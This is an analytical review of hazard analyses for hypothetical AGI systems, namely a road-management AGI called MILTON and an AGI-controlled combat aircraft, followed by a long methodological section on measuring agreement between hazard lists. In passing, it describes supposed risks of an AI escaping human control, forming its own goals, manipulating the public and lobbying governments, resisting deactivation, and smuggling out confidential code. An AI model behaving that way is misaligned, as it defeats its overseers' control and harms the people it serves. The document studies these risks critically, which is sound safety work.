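The team acknowledges that leaving out interactions between other actors was a limitation and says that it hid further risks. For example, if MILTON's controllers switched it off after a fault, the police, the emergency services and drivers would have to communicate with each other to keep traffic moving. The analysis did not address the important safety question of whether they could, because it did not consider breaks in those links.

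The reason was probably the amount of work, since the other 515 links, at seven entries each, would have added about 3,600 entries. The team also described the tasks at a high level to keep the analysis manageable. The five tasks have 15 one-way links between them, while 37 separate sub-tasks could have had up to 1,332. These choices are reasonable, but they limit which hazards the list can include before anyone starts looking for them.

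### Tracing entries to their sources

EAST-BL produced the first half of each entry, in which some piece of information fails to reach somebody. The analysts had to supply the consequence from what they knew or assumed. The table divides three of the printed entries into these two parts. The division is an interpretation, because the team did not record where each part came from.

| Entry | From the method | From the invented description | From earlier writing on AGI |
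|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle manufacturers don't get crash data from MILTON, so they don't make cars safer | The data doesn't arrive | Manufacturers depend on MILTON for crash data | Nothing |
| MILTON doesn't receive its objectives, so it may choose its own functions and leave human control | The objectives don't arrive | People set the objectives and pass them to MILTON as information | An AGI may form its own goals and escape control |
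| Controllers don't learn what MILTON is imagining, so they can't control it if its plans are harmful | The imagined scenarios don't arrive | MILTON simulates courses of action and can report them | An AGI's plans may conflict with people's goals |

The crash data entry would make just as much sense if MILTON were an ordinary traffic control centre. This suggests a quick test for any list of AGI hazards, which is to replace the AGI with a conventional computer system and see which entries still make sense. The article prints 12 social entries as examples of risks to MILTON's four goals, and all 12 still make sense after that replacement. They are hazards of relying on shared data and may well be real, but road authorities could have found them without imagining an AGI.

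The entry about objectives fails the test. A conventional system that received no objectives would stop or carry on with its old ones. The claim that MILTON "may choose to perform its own functions" assumes that an AGI without instructions would develop its own goals, which does not follow from the broken link. The team drew on the AGI literature when it built the networks, and the 2021 review already had a category for an AGI removing itself from human control. The reappearance of that risk in the MILTON list is therefore not independent evidence for it.

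The entry about imagination shows how the wording of the system's description affects the number of entries. The article prints six of the 21 entries about leaving human control. Five of these concern the same link, from MILTON to its controllers, and differ mainly in what fails to reach the controllers: MILTON's explanations, behaviour, plans, imagined scenarios or awareness. If the team had called all of this "MILTON's reasoning and conduct", it would have listed one entry instead of five.

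Public relations is the clearest case of a finding that came from the description of the system. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* reports that managing public relations "emerged as a critical task" and that earlier AGI research had not identified the risks around it. But the team had made public relations one of MILTON's five tasks and connected it to all the others. Seven of the 15 task links start or end at public relations, so breaking the links was bound to produce many entries about it. The idea is still useful, because a public that distrusts the system may demand its removal, and an analyst who thought only about engineering would probably miss that. However, the idea came from the workshops, and EAST-BL then repeated it across many entries.

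In the article's discussion section, the team suggests that MILTON might run a social media campaign against human drivers, lobby governments, influence insurers to raise premiums, or even recommend abolishing the road system because roads kill so many people. These are the article's most alarming possibilities, and none of them involves a broken link, because MILTON's messages all arrive as it intends.

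These scenarios combine the description with the literature. In the description, MILTON reaches pedestrians and cyclists through media and apps, which gives it the means to manipulate them. The motive comes from writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent with almost any main goal will pursue sub-goals such as acquiring resources and avoiding deactivation. Someone who asked only for the hazard list, without the discussion, might not see these scenarios.

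### Changing the description on purpose

An analyst can test how much a hazard list depends on the system's description by changing the description and seeing how the list changes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes such an exercise for people who make safety decisions about advanced AI. An expert secretly prepares changes to the system, such as halving the capacity of its overseers or adding a second copy. The decision-makers then predict how the hazards would shift and which safety claims would weaken.

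The exercise works well for MILTON, although it was not designed for it. Suppose a neighbouring state builds its own AGI to manage its roads. Each system might relieve its own congestion by sending traffic across the border. The MILTON list cannot include that hazard because the description contains only one AGI. Analysts would have to add the second AGI and its links to the networks before they could find the hazard with EAST-BL.

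Suppose the government halves the group that monitors MILTON. The messages and links stay the same, so a literal EAST-BL analysis gives the same 363 entries. But the controllers now have half as much time to read MILTON's messages, and the system is surely more dangerous. When a change obviously matters but leaves the list the same, the analyst has found something the method can't detect.

Removing an assumption shows which entries depend on it. Without the public relations task, for example, seven of the 15 task links disappear, along with every entry that came from them. A reader who doubts that an AGI would manage its own public relations can discount those entries and keep the rest.

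This is much easier if the analysts have numbered their assumptions and noted beside each entry which ones it depends on. Doing so for all 363 entries would be tedious, so a team could start with the entries about loss of control and self-preservation. There are at most 24 of these, and they are the most dependent on what the team believed about AGI.

### The combat aircraft

The same eight people wrote three papers on an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) analysed it in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* using only WDA-BN, a method for working out what happens when a function or purpose of the system fails. They concluded that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other things the system is supposed to value, or when it becomes "super-intelligent" and people can no longer manage it, rather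 than when it performs poorly.

Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023), in *Summoning the demon?*, applied three methods to the aircraft and reached the same conclusion in almost the same words. This agreement across methods is weak evidence that the conclusion is robust, because the same people were imagining the same aircraft with the same beliefs about AGI. They would probably have reached a similar result even if the methods had contributed very little.

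The fullest version is *When tomorrow comes* (2024), in which Salmon and colleagues used WDA-BN and EAST-BL and grouped the risks into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance
- goal alignment
- super-intelligence
- over-control
- enfeeblement, a term that in AI safety usually means people losing abilities because they depend on machines

*When tomorrow comes* argues that existing defence design processes can deal with most of the performance risks, but that conventional safety management systems have never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence. This is a useful warning for a defence ministry whose safety staff are used to engine failures and lost radio signals. But the 2021 review had listed unsafe goals and loss of control three years earlier, so the warning doesn't show that the methods discovered these risks.

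It is also hard to see how a rule about failure would lead an analyst to identify super-intelligence as a risk. Goal alignment is easier to derive from such a rule. If the diagram includes a value such as protecting civilians, the analyst can suppose that the system fails to uphold it and ask what the aircraft would do. But an AGI that becomes too clever to manage has gained a function that was not in the diagram, rather than lost one. The analysts probably had super-intelligence in mind before they began, as the MILTON team did with its scenarios of manipulation.

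MILTON's risk categories mostly follow its stated goals, so they show which goal is under threat. The aircraft's categories are closer to causes, and each needs a different response, so the 2024 paper recommends controls on AGI developers, controls inside the AGI and controls in the wider system. This makes the aircraft's categories more helpful to an analyst who has to make recommendations from a long list of risks.

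### The authors' limits and their reasons for going ahead

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* discloses most of the study's weaknesses, including that nobody outside the MILTON team validated the networks or the risks. The study also left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, including cyberattacks, because it examined whether information arrives, not how it travels. This is a large omission for a system that communicates through apps and social media. The limitations section ends by accurately saying that the article presents "only a sub-set of potential risks", but the conclusion, immediately after it, calls the same work a "comprehensive risks analysis".

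The team did include people who had developed EAST and EAST-BL, and it had long experience of road safety. The team also argues that no experts were available, since nobody was developing an AGI to manage roads. That is true of MILTON as a whole, but people who run traffic control centres could have judged whether the networks made sense, and AI researchers outside the team could have judged the assumptions about MILTON's goals and abilities. Dekker and Woods consulted working air traffic controllers about free flight, which did not exist either.

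The main reason for doing the analysis anyway is timing. McLean and colleagues note that road authorities have been slow to respond to the risks of new technologies such as mobile phones and autonomous vehicles, and they expect the authorities to adopt AGI quickly. The researchers consider it unacceptable to wait for the first AGI before working on regulation and risk management. They cite the argument that there may be only one chance to get the design right, because an AGI that improves itself could make the original safeguards ineffective.

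This is a good argument for starting early, but it gives no reason to trust the resulting list. A hurried safeguard based on a wrong entry could waste the time that starting early was meant to save. The argument is strongest for the parts of the work that would be useful even if most of the 363 entries were wrong. One is the team's conclusion that an AGI's controllers must be able to see what it knows, simulates and plans. Designers of many kinds of AI system can consider that requirement now, without expecting a system like MILTON to be built. The team also had to state in the workshops who would own the AGI, who would monitor it and what it could control, which 13 of the 16 articles in the review had not done.

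### Analyses from 2025 and 2026

More recent analyses have mostly used STPA and its relatives, on systems much closer to existing ones. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out confidential code. Mylius took the system description from a paper by other researchers and assumed that somebody had already identified the hazards. Borrowing the description is an advantage over MILTON because the analyst could not shape it to suit the analysis, but any mistakes in it carry over.

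*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also uses STPA, and highlights commands given at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. These problems may be especially hard to handle because an AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. EAST-BL has no prompt for them because a late message still arrives, although an analyst could count it as a broken link.

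Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, took the most care over the sources of their description. They analysed a coding agent at a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from real companies' published safety frameworks, laws and research. They listed the sources for each basic assumption about the company's safeguards. In one of their three analyses, when the published frameworks and laws did not mention part of the control structure, they recorded an absence instead of inventing something. For instance, they found that the published material names somebody who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can restrict it. They conclude only that outsiders can't confirm that anyone has this power.

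They then compared each requirement of the published design with other evidence and marked it as evidenced, violated or unknown. The MILTON team had filled its gaps by consensus, so a reader can't tell a well-supported link from a guess. An analysis of an imagined AGI would have far more unknowns, but the same marking would show readers which hazards depend on them.

Carlucci and colleagues also expect that other analysts, given the same sources, could well draw a different control structure and list different hazards. They call their own results "one defensible application of each method". Nobody appears to have tested this by having an independent team repeat any of these analyses, whether of MILTON, the aircraft or the more recent systems. A second team could analyse MILTON before any AGI exists, because it would need only the written description, but it would have to draw its own networks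 before looking at the published ones.

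## Measuring how far two hazard lists agree

Comparing a second team's hazard list for MILTON with the original 363 entries would take two steps. People would first decide which entries describe the same hazard, and then use a formula to turn the matches into a score. Their choices at either step can change the score a great deal even though the lists stay the same.

### Deciding which entries match

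Two analysts rarely word a hazard the same way. When Potts and colleagues compared the HFMEA and SWIFT lists for the warfarin clinic, they sorted the entries into full matches, partial matches and non-matches. For example, they counted "Fail to identify need for physical examination" on the SWIFT list as a full match for "Failure to consider physical examination" on the HFMEA list.

Other risks were harder to match one to one. The SWIFT group recorded one risk, that a patient is unaware of an invitation, while the HFMEA group recorded two, one for each of two kinds of invitation that might not arrive. Potts and colleagues counted this as one matched risk on the SWIFT list and two on the HFMEA list, so the number of matches depended on which list they started from.

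Some entries in the two lists overlap only partly. The HFMEA group worried that staff might not know about a patient's special requirements, while the SWIFT group worried that staff might not know about transport needs. Transport is one kind of special requirement, and Potts and colleagues counted the two entries as a partial match for both lists. Yet they counted two narrow SWIFT risks about the clinic's records as fully matched because broader HFMEA risks covered them. Either treatment is reasonable, but anyone repeating the comparison would need to know which to use.

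A written rule helps. The one below keeps the three categories and applies them to the hospital where an AI agent orders medicines.

| Decision | Rule | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | The same event with the same consequence, whatever the wording | "The suspension never reaches the AI, which keeps ordering" and "The AI misses the stop command and goes on placing orders" |
| Partial match | One entry covers only part of the other, or the event is the same and the consequence differs | "The AI gives the pharmacist false information" and "The AI overstates the stock of one medicine" |
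| No match | Different events, even if one could cause the other | "The pharmacist can't see the stock levels" and "The pharmacist approves ten times the amount needed" |

The last row is the most debatable, but even if the hospital let the pharmacist see the stock levels, the pharmacist could still approve too much for some other reason.

The matchers also need a rule for hazards that one team splits into several entries. Suppose a second team wrote one entry to cover the five similar entries about MILTON's controllers, and each team also had five entries that the other lacked. Counting the shared material as five hazards gives an overlap of 5 out of 15, or 33%. Counting it as one hazard gives 1 out of 11, or 9%. Before counting, the matchers should therefore merge the two lists into one set of distinct hazards, at a level of detail they have fixed in advance.

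They also have to decide how much to count a partial match. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the HFMEA list and 11 had a partial one. The overlap is 28% if partial matches are excluded, 37% if each counts as half a match, as Potts and colleagues did in one calculation, and 46% if each counts as a full match. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, scored generously, giving credit for mentioning a problem even if the description was incomplete. Reporting the lowest and highest figures shows readers how much the result depends on this choice.

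### Matchers disagree as well

Much of the research on matching comes from usability testing, in which evaluators list the problems people would have with a website or program. Hornbaek and Frokjaer (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, had 52 novice evaluators match the same set of problems using one of four techniques. The number of matches and the way problems were grouped differed between techniques. One technique treated problems as similar if they had similar solutions. At the hospital, putting the stock levels on the pharmacist's screen might prevent both events in the last row of the table, so someone using that technique could count them as the same.

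In a separate study, Hornbaek and Frokjaer had 50 novices match problems alone and then in teams, while ten experts matched the same problems independently. Measured agreement between evaluators was about 40% whoever did the matching, but the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. So two matchers can get the same score by pairing different problems. Hornbaek and Frokjaer suggest researchers shouldn't assume a correct matching exists.

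Whether matchers work alone also matters. Hvannberg and Law, in *Novice Evaluators' Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively*, found that eight novices merged and discarded more usability problems in pairs than individually, and became more confident. The study was small, but it suggests that people who compare lists together may find more overlap than one person working alone.

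All these evaluators could look at the product they were describing. Entries about an imagined AGI can be as vague as "MILTON leaves human control", so matching them is probably harder, although nobody seems to have tested this.

The best protection is to have two people match the lists independently, without knowing which analyst or method produced each entry, and to report how often they agreed before discussing the matches. Potts and colleagues reported this, and their first attempt reached a kappa of only 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A final consensus doesn't remove that uncertainty, so it is worth calculating the lists' agreement score from each matcher's decisions as well. Software makes matching repeatable but not necessarily right. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues found in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) that comparing words missed many matches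 that comparing meanings picked up.

### Turning matches into a score

Suppose a panel of experts considers 100 candidate hazards for the hospital's AI, accepts 24 and rejects 76. Its decisions are the reference analysis. An analyst who hasn't seen them picks 20 hazards from the same 100 candidates, including 12 that the panel accepted. Every candidate then falls into one of four groups:

- 12 hits (H), which both the panel and the analyst picked
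- 12 misses (M), which only the panel picked
- 8 false alarms (FA), which only the analyst picked
- 68 correct rejections (CR), which neither picked

The usual scores combine these counts in different ways. The last column shows what happens if the organisers add 600 absurd candidates, such as a meteorite hitting the drug store, and both the panel and the analyst reject them all.

| Score | Formula | With CR = 68 | With CR = 668 |
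|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | H / (H + M) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False alarm rate | FA / (FA + CR) | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Jaccard overlap | H / (H + M + FA) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)) | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The hit rate is the share of the panel's hazards that the analyst found. It depends on which list is the reference. If the analyst's list were the reference, the panel would have found 12 of 20 hazards, a hit rate of 0.60. When two analysts have equal standing, neither list is the natural reference, so a comparison should give both hit rates. The Jaccard overlap needs no reference list because it is the number of shared hazards divided by the number of distinct hazards on the two lists combined.

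Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The panel and the analyst agree on 80 of the 100 candidates, including those both reject. If they had picked 24 and 20 candidates at random, they would have agreed on about 66. Kappa is the improvement over chance, about 14 candidates, divided by the largest possible improvement, about 34.

MCC is a correlation between the two sets of decisions and runs from −1 to +1. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* treats 0.8 as strong, 0.5 as moderate and 0.2 as weak. It treats a hit rate above 0.8 and a false alarm rate below 0.2 as acceptable. These thresholds are conventions and don't show that a list scoring 0.8 is good enough for a safety decision. They also differ between statistics. In *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, Lewis and Sauro reproduce a common scale for kappa that labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate",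 so the analyst's 0.42 would get a better label as a kappa than as an MCC.

### Correct rejections that nobody can count

Adding the 600 absurd candidates raises MCC from 0.42 to 0.53, past the threshold for a moderate correlation, even though the panel and the analyst still agree on the same 12 hazards. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* would classify a difference of 0.11 between two methods as moderate.

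The article's own participants worked with closed lists. In one task, they placed each of 37 contributory factors at one of eight levels of the road transport system. For each factor, choosing the same level on both occasions counted as one hit and seven correct rejections, while choosing a different level counted as one miss, one false alarm and six correct rejections. A person who changed every answer would therefore have a false alarm rate of 1 in 7, or 0.14, which is within the acceptable range. The article acknowledges that its low false alarm rates are partly an artefact of the many correct rejections, and suggests ruling out implausible options in future studies.

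When two analysts list the hazards of an imagined AGI, there are no such correct rejections, because each starts from a blank page and nobody can count the hazards that both left out. Lewis and Sauro distinguish classification, in which people sort a fixed set of items, from discovery, in which they create the items. Kappa is suitable for classification, but in discovery the table has no entries for items that both people missed.

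The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between two hazard lists depends on how many non-hazards researchers decide to count as correct rejections. With 12 hits (H), 12 misses (M) and 8 false alarms (FA), entering zero correct rejections gives an MCC of −0.45, as if the two lists contradicted each other. Eight correct rejections give exactly 0, and 68 give 0.42. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (Crall, 2023) proves that as correct rejections increase without limit, MCC approaches H / √((H + FA)(H + M)), which is 0.55 here.

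Crall wrote about software that finds objects in photographs, where the number of places without an object is practically unlimited. Ecologists had the same problem when they measured how often two species live together, because adding sites where neither would ever live could make the species look more closely associated.

A study of AGI hazards can obtain real correct rejections by comparing prompts. Two people who apply STPA to the same diagram of the hospital answer the same ten prompts, and each either finds a hazard at a prompt or doesn't. A prompt that both leave empty is a correct rejection. However, they may answer the same prompt with different hazards, so the matchers still have to read the answers. The organisers also have to supply the diagram, so the test doesn't cover drawing it, which is an important part of the work. The participants in *Testing the reliability of accident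 analysis methods* received finished diagrams for two of the three methods, and according to the article, their results would have been less reliable if they had drawn their own.

The organisers can also run a second round once both analysts have finished. They combine the lists, add some decoys that they believe are not hazards, and ask each analyst to accept or reject every item. Kappa and MCC are then meaningful, but they measure whether analysts recognise a hazard, which is easier than thinking of it. The number of decoys still affects the scores, so the organisers should fix it in advance and report it.

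In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods on a hypothetical system by hit rate, false alarm rate and MCC. In any such comparison, the last two scores depend on how the researchers counted correct rejections, so a reader should check this before relying on them.

### What to report when analysts list hazards freely

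Without a closed set of candidate hazards, the safest results to report are the numbers of shared and unshared hazards and the Jaccard overlap. Usability researchers call this overlap "any-two agreement" and, when there are more than two lists, average it across all pairs. The range is also worth reporting. In one of Lewis and Sauro's examples with four evaluators, the average across pairs was 41%, but individual pairs ranged from 25% to 48%.

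Some researchers prefer positive agreement, which is 2H / (2H + M + FA), or 0.55 in the hospital example. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, show that it contains the same information as the Jaccard overlap, since either can be calculated from the other. But 0.55 looks much better than the Jaccard overlap of 0.38, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which measure each study used.

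Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017) derive the same formula in a different way in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*. They wanted a kappa for radiologists, who report the abnormalities they see in a scan but don't list everything that looks normal. As the number of possible findings grows, two people become less likely to pick the same one by chance, so the correction for chance shrinks toward zero and kappa approaches positive agreement. They advise using the ordinary kappa when it is reasonable to specify the number of possible findings.

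Their paper also gives a confidence interval. For the hospital, positive agreement of 0.55 has a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.71, which corresponds to a Jaccard overlap between 0.23 and 0.55. A comparison based on 32 distinct hazards is therefore imprecise even if the matching is perfect. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation assumes that matches are independent. Hazards are often missed in groups. For example, an analyst who leaves a link out of the diagram will miss every hazard on that link. Carpentier and colleagues had a similar problem with multiple findings from the same patient, so they repeatedly drew random samples of whole patients and recalculated the score each time. A hazard study could do the same with whole links or control actions.

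Grouping entries into categories before comparing two lists makes their agreement look higher. In Carpentier and colleagues' data, two radiologists examined scans of 84 children, and their agreement was 0.82 on individual findings but 0.92 on whether each child had any abnormality. The effect could be much larger for lists of AGI hazards. Two lists that each had an entry in all six categories of the 2021 review, which include "unsafe goals" and "loss of control", would agree perfectly by category even if they shared no entries.

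A combined list also makes a poor reference. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* points out that if researchers treat everything the evaluators found as the total, a lone evaluator always finds 100% of the problems, and two evaluators with no findings in common still average 50%. An analyst who reports finding "80% of the hazards" may only mean 80% of those that somebody in the study found.

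### When a false alarm is a real hazard

To call a finding a "false alarm" is to assume that the reference list is right. Nielsen and Molich listed the usability problems in four interfaces and then asked evaluators to look for problems. In every experiment the evaluators found some that Nielsen and Molich had missed, so the lists had to be extended. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode asked experts to review the false alarms from a test of Net-HARMS, and the experts' analysis showed that these might be credible risks.

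This can change a score substantially. Suppose reviewers decide that five of the analyst's eight false alarms are real hazards at the hospital. The reference list grows from 24 hazards to 29, and the analyst's list, though unchanged, now has 17 hits. The hit rate rises from 0.50 to 0.59, and MCC from 0.42 to 0.62.

But a review that covers only the false alarms is biased in the analyst's favour, because it can't lower the analyst's score. The reviewers should also judge the hits and misses, without knowing which list each entry came from, because the panel may have accepted some hazards that aren't real.

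When a reviewer calls an entry on an AGI hazard list credible, they mean only that it seems plausible, and many things can seem plausible about a system with unknown abilities. "Unmatched entry" is a more accurate label than "false alarm" until someone has a reason to reject the entry.

### Agreement on ratings

Two analysts can list the same hazards and still disagree about which ones matter. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (1998), four evaluators each chose the ten most severe problems from a combined list of 93. No problem was on all four top-ten lists. Eleven were on more than one, including four that only one or two evaluators had originally detected. Researchers therefore need to test ratings separately from the lists, as Carvalho and Melo do for safety practitioners' ratings of workplace risks in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*.

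Ratings also need different statistics, because raters can disagree by a little or a lot. Severity ratings of 4 and 5 are closer than ratings of 1 and 5, whereas a hit is either present or absent. For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the hazards rather than from differences between the raters or from error.

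Suppose one analyst rates the severity of four hazards 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the second analyst's ratings are always one point higher. The intraclass correlation is 0.77 in the version that requires the same numbers and 1 in the version that ignores a constant difference between raters, so a report has to name the version. A constant difference could matter a lot in HFMEA, because one extra point may turn a yellow hazard amber and send it on for further analysis.

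The intraclass correlation also depends on which hazards people rate. If every hazard of an imagined AGI gets a 4 or a 5, the hazards hardly differ, and the statistic can be close to zero even though no two ratings are more than a point apart. The share of hazards that received identical ratings, or ratings within one point, is useful to report alongside the correlation.

Analysts should rate the hazards independently before discussing them. Potts and colleagues cite a study by Ashley and Armitage in which a team's agreed severity ratings differed from the average of its members' individual ratings. Each analyst should also rate every hazard on the combined list, as the four usability evaluators did. Comparing ratings for only the 12 shared hazards in the hospital study would leave out the other 20, which may be the hardest to judge.

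## Whether the same or different analysts produce the same list

Researchers have compared analysts' results in hospitals, factories, transport and the chemical industry, and agreement has usually been low. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a hypothetical AI system, so applying these findings to AGI takes some inference.

### STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* is the closest test to the AGI analyses, because it includes STPA and EAST-BL as well as Net-HARMS. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions. Intra-rater reliability and concurrent validity were weak to moderate for all three methods, and no method did significantly better than the others.

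The lack of a significant difference gives an analyst no reason to prefer one of the three methods for its reliability. The methods may still differ in reliability, since a test with too few participants can miss a real difference.

The study did not measure inter-rater reliability, so it does not show whether two people using STPA on the same description would find the same hazards.

### Thirty analysts and one collision

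The same group did compare analysts with one another in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. Thirty practitioners analysed the Uber collision twice, using three methods for explaining accidents. In AcciMap, analysts place contributing factors at different levels of the system and link them. In STAMP-CAST, which shares its theory with STPA, they match each factor to a command or feedback channel and classify how it failed. In AcciNet, they match factors to tasks and classify them. For each method, the participants practised in small groups for half an hour, then worked alone for an hour under exam conditions.

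| Method | Hit rate against own earlier work (mean) | MCC against own earlier work (mean) | Hit rate against other analysts (median) | MCC against other analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Only a little over half of participants' choices in the second session matched their choices from four weeks earlier. No method came close to the acceptable hit rate of 0.8.

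The two columns cover different groups of people, which may explain why those using STAMP-CAST agreed with others slightly more than with themselves. The comparison between analysts used only ten of the 30, all with several years' experience, and only their second session, after they had received the training twice.

The researchers recommend STAMP-CAST to practitioners who work alone or in small teams, because it had the highest agreement between analysts. Some of its lead may come from the test materials. With STAMP-CAST, participants matched 17 factors to 14 channels and may have placed some by elimination, whereas AcciMap had 37 factors and AcciNet had 35. The statistical evidence for the lead is also weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. The ten participants form 45 pairs, but the researchers counted each pair in both directions to get 90 comparisons per method. The MCC is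 the same in both directions, so half of those values were duplicates.

Agreement was lowest where participants had the most freedom. When participants repeated an AcciMap analysis, the hit rate against their own earlier work was 0.76 for placing factors at one of eight levels, but 0.36 for drawing links, where any factor could connect to any other. Between analysts, the hit rates were 0.57 and 0.27.

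The participants analysed a real collision, using a written account of it and a list of factors that the researchers supplied to isolate the effect of the methods. Someone analysing an imagined AGI has to invent the system, draw the diagram and think of every hazard, and can differ from another analyst at each stage. Two analysts' lists of hazards for such a system seem likely to agree less than these analyses did, but that is an inference from the AcciMap result and the design of the test.

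### Lists that teams wrote for themselves

The 2009 hospital study by Shebl, Franklin and Barber, discussed in Westgard QC's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, fits this expectation. Its two groups included several professions and came from two hospitals in one NHS trust. They used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the parent method of HFMEA, to examine how staff give patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

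Both groups divided the process into five similar steps, from starting the antibiotic to stopping or continuing it. Each then listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. The study reports this overlap as 17% of all 100 entries. It is 20% of the 83 distinct failures (the Jaccard index) and 34% of each list. Some of the 66 unshared failures may reflect real differences in how the two hospitals handled the drugs.

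Giving two AGI analysts the same diagram would therefore remove one source of disagreement, but their lists could still differ a great deal.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reviews two smaller studies of complete analyses. Goncalves Filho and colleagues compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The STAMP-CAST analyses shared 65% of their causal factors, and the AcciMap analyses shared 38%. Overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. With only four analyses, one unusual analyst could have changed these figures a lot.

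In the other study, Igene and colleagues had three teams apply AcciMap in healthcare. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links between causes. They were more consistent about the people and processes directly involved than about factors higher up in the organisation. This is discouraging for hazard analysis of AGI, because many of the hazards in the MILTON and coding agent analyses depend on organisational questions, such as who can restrict the system.

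### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The chemical industry has compared professional teams in much more detail. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The teams came from organisations that do or review this kind of work, including Det Norske Veritas and the UK's Health and Safety Executive. They received the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff.

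Each team began by identifying hazards in its own way. Some worked backwards from a major accident to its causes, some worked forwards from the failure of individual devices, and others went through the plant area by area with checklists of possible releases. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams found the most important hazardous events.

Six of the teams then estimated how often each event in the same set would happen. Their estimates differed so much that the project ran a second round, in which everyone used the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

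| Event | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The common assumptions removed most of the disagreement about these two pipes, but much less of it for the unloading arms. Lauridsen and colleagues present the truck arm as the exception to a general improvement, but in their figures the range for the truck tank widened, because one team's second estimate was more than 600 times its first.

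The six teams mostly agreed on which events were most and least likely, even though their frequency estimates were far apart. They all put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team ranked events by how many independent things would have to go wrong first, rather than by estimated frequency, and put the same rupture among the most likely. A ranking may therefore be more reliable than the estimates behind it, but only among analysts who use the same ranking method.

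The ammonia teams' agreement on the main events suggests that separate AGI teams would probably list the same broad hazards, such as the system escaping human control, but disagree about how they would come about. However, the ammonia teams could see which tanks, pipes and unloading arms might leak. AGI teams have no existing system to inspect, so they might agree mainly because they had read the same books.

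Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which the error range each team gave for its own results was much narrower than the spread between teams. The margin of error stated in a single analysis may therefore not cover what another team would have concluded.

### Severity and likelihood ratings

The two hospital groups in the antibiotic study also differed markedly in how they scored failures. FMEA teams multiply a failure's scores for severity, probability and detectability to get its priority number, which magnifies small differences in scoring. Scores of 4 on all three scales give 64, while scores of 5 give 125. The groups' priorities differed as a result, so the problems a hospital spent money on would have depended on which group's analysis it used.

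Ratings can be unreliable even when analysts start from the same hazards. Carvalho and Melo gave 44 analysts identical descriptions, pictures and videos of six risks in an airbag factory, such as tripping, noise and being hit by a forklift. The analysts rated each risk using four methods based on risk matrices, which combine categories of likelihood and severity into a risk level. Agreement between analysts on the risk level was between 0 and 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Five months later, 39 of them repeated the exercise, and agreement with their own earlier ratings was between 0.2 and 0.6.

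The analysts agreed more about severity than about likelihood. For three of the risks, over 80% of the severity ratings matched when analysts used the two simplest methods. Carvalho and Melo attribute this to clear descriptions of each severity level. Likelihood ratings would probably be even less reliable for AGI, because analysts have no experience with it comparable to what safety practitioners know about how often people trip in factories.

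Experts can disagree even when they rate the output of existing AI systems. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences. They then used eight five-point scales, including the severity and likelihood of potential harm. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation for a single rater, was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the scale. Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

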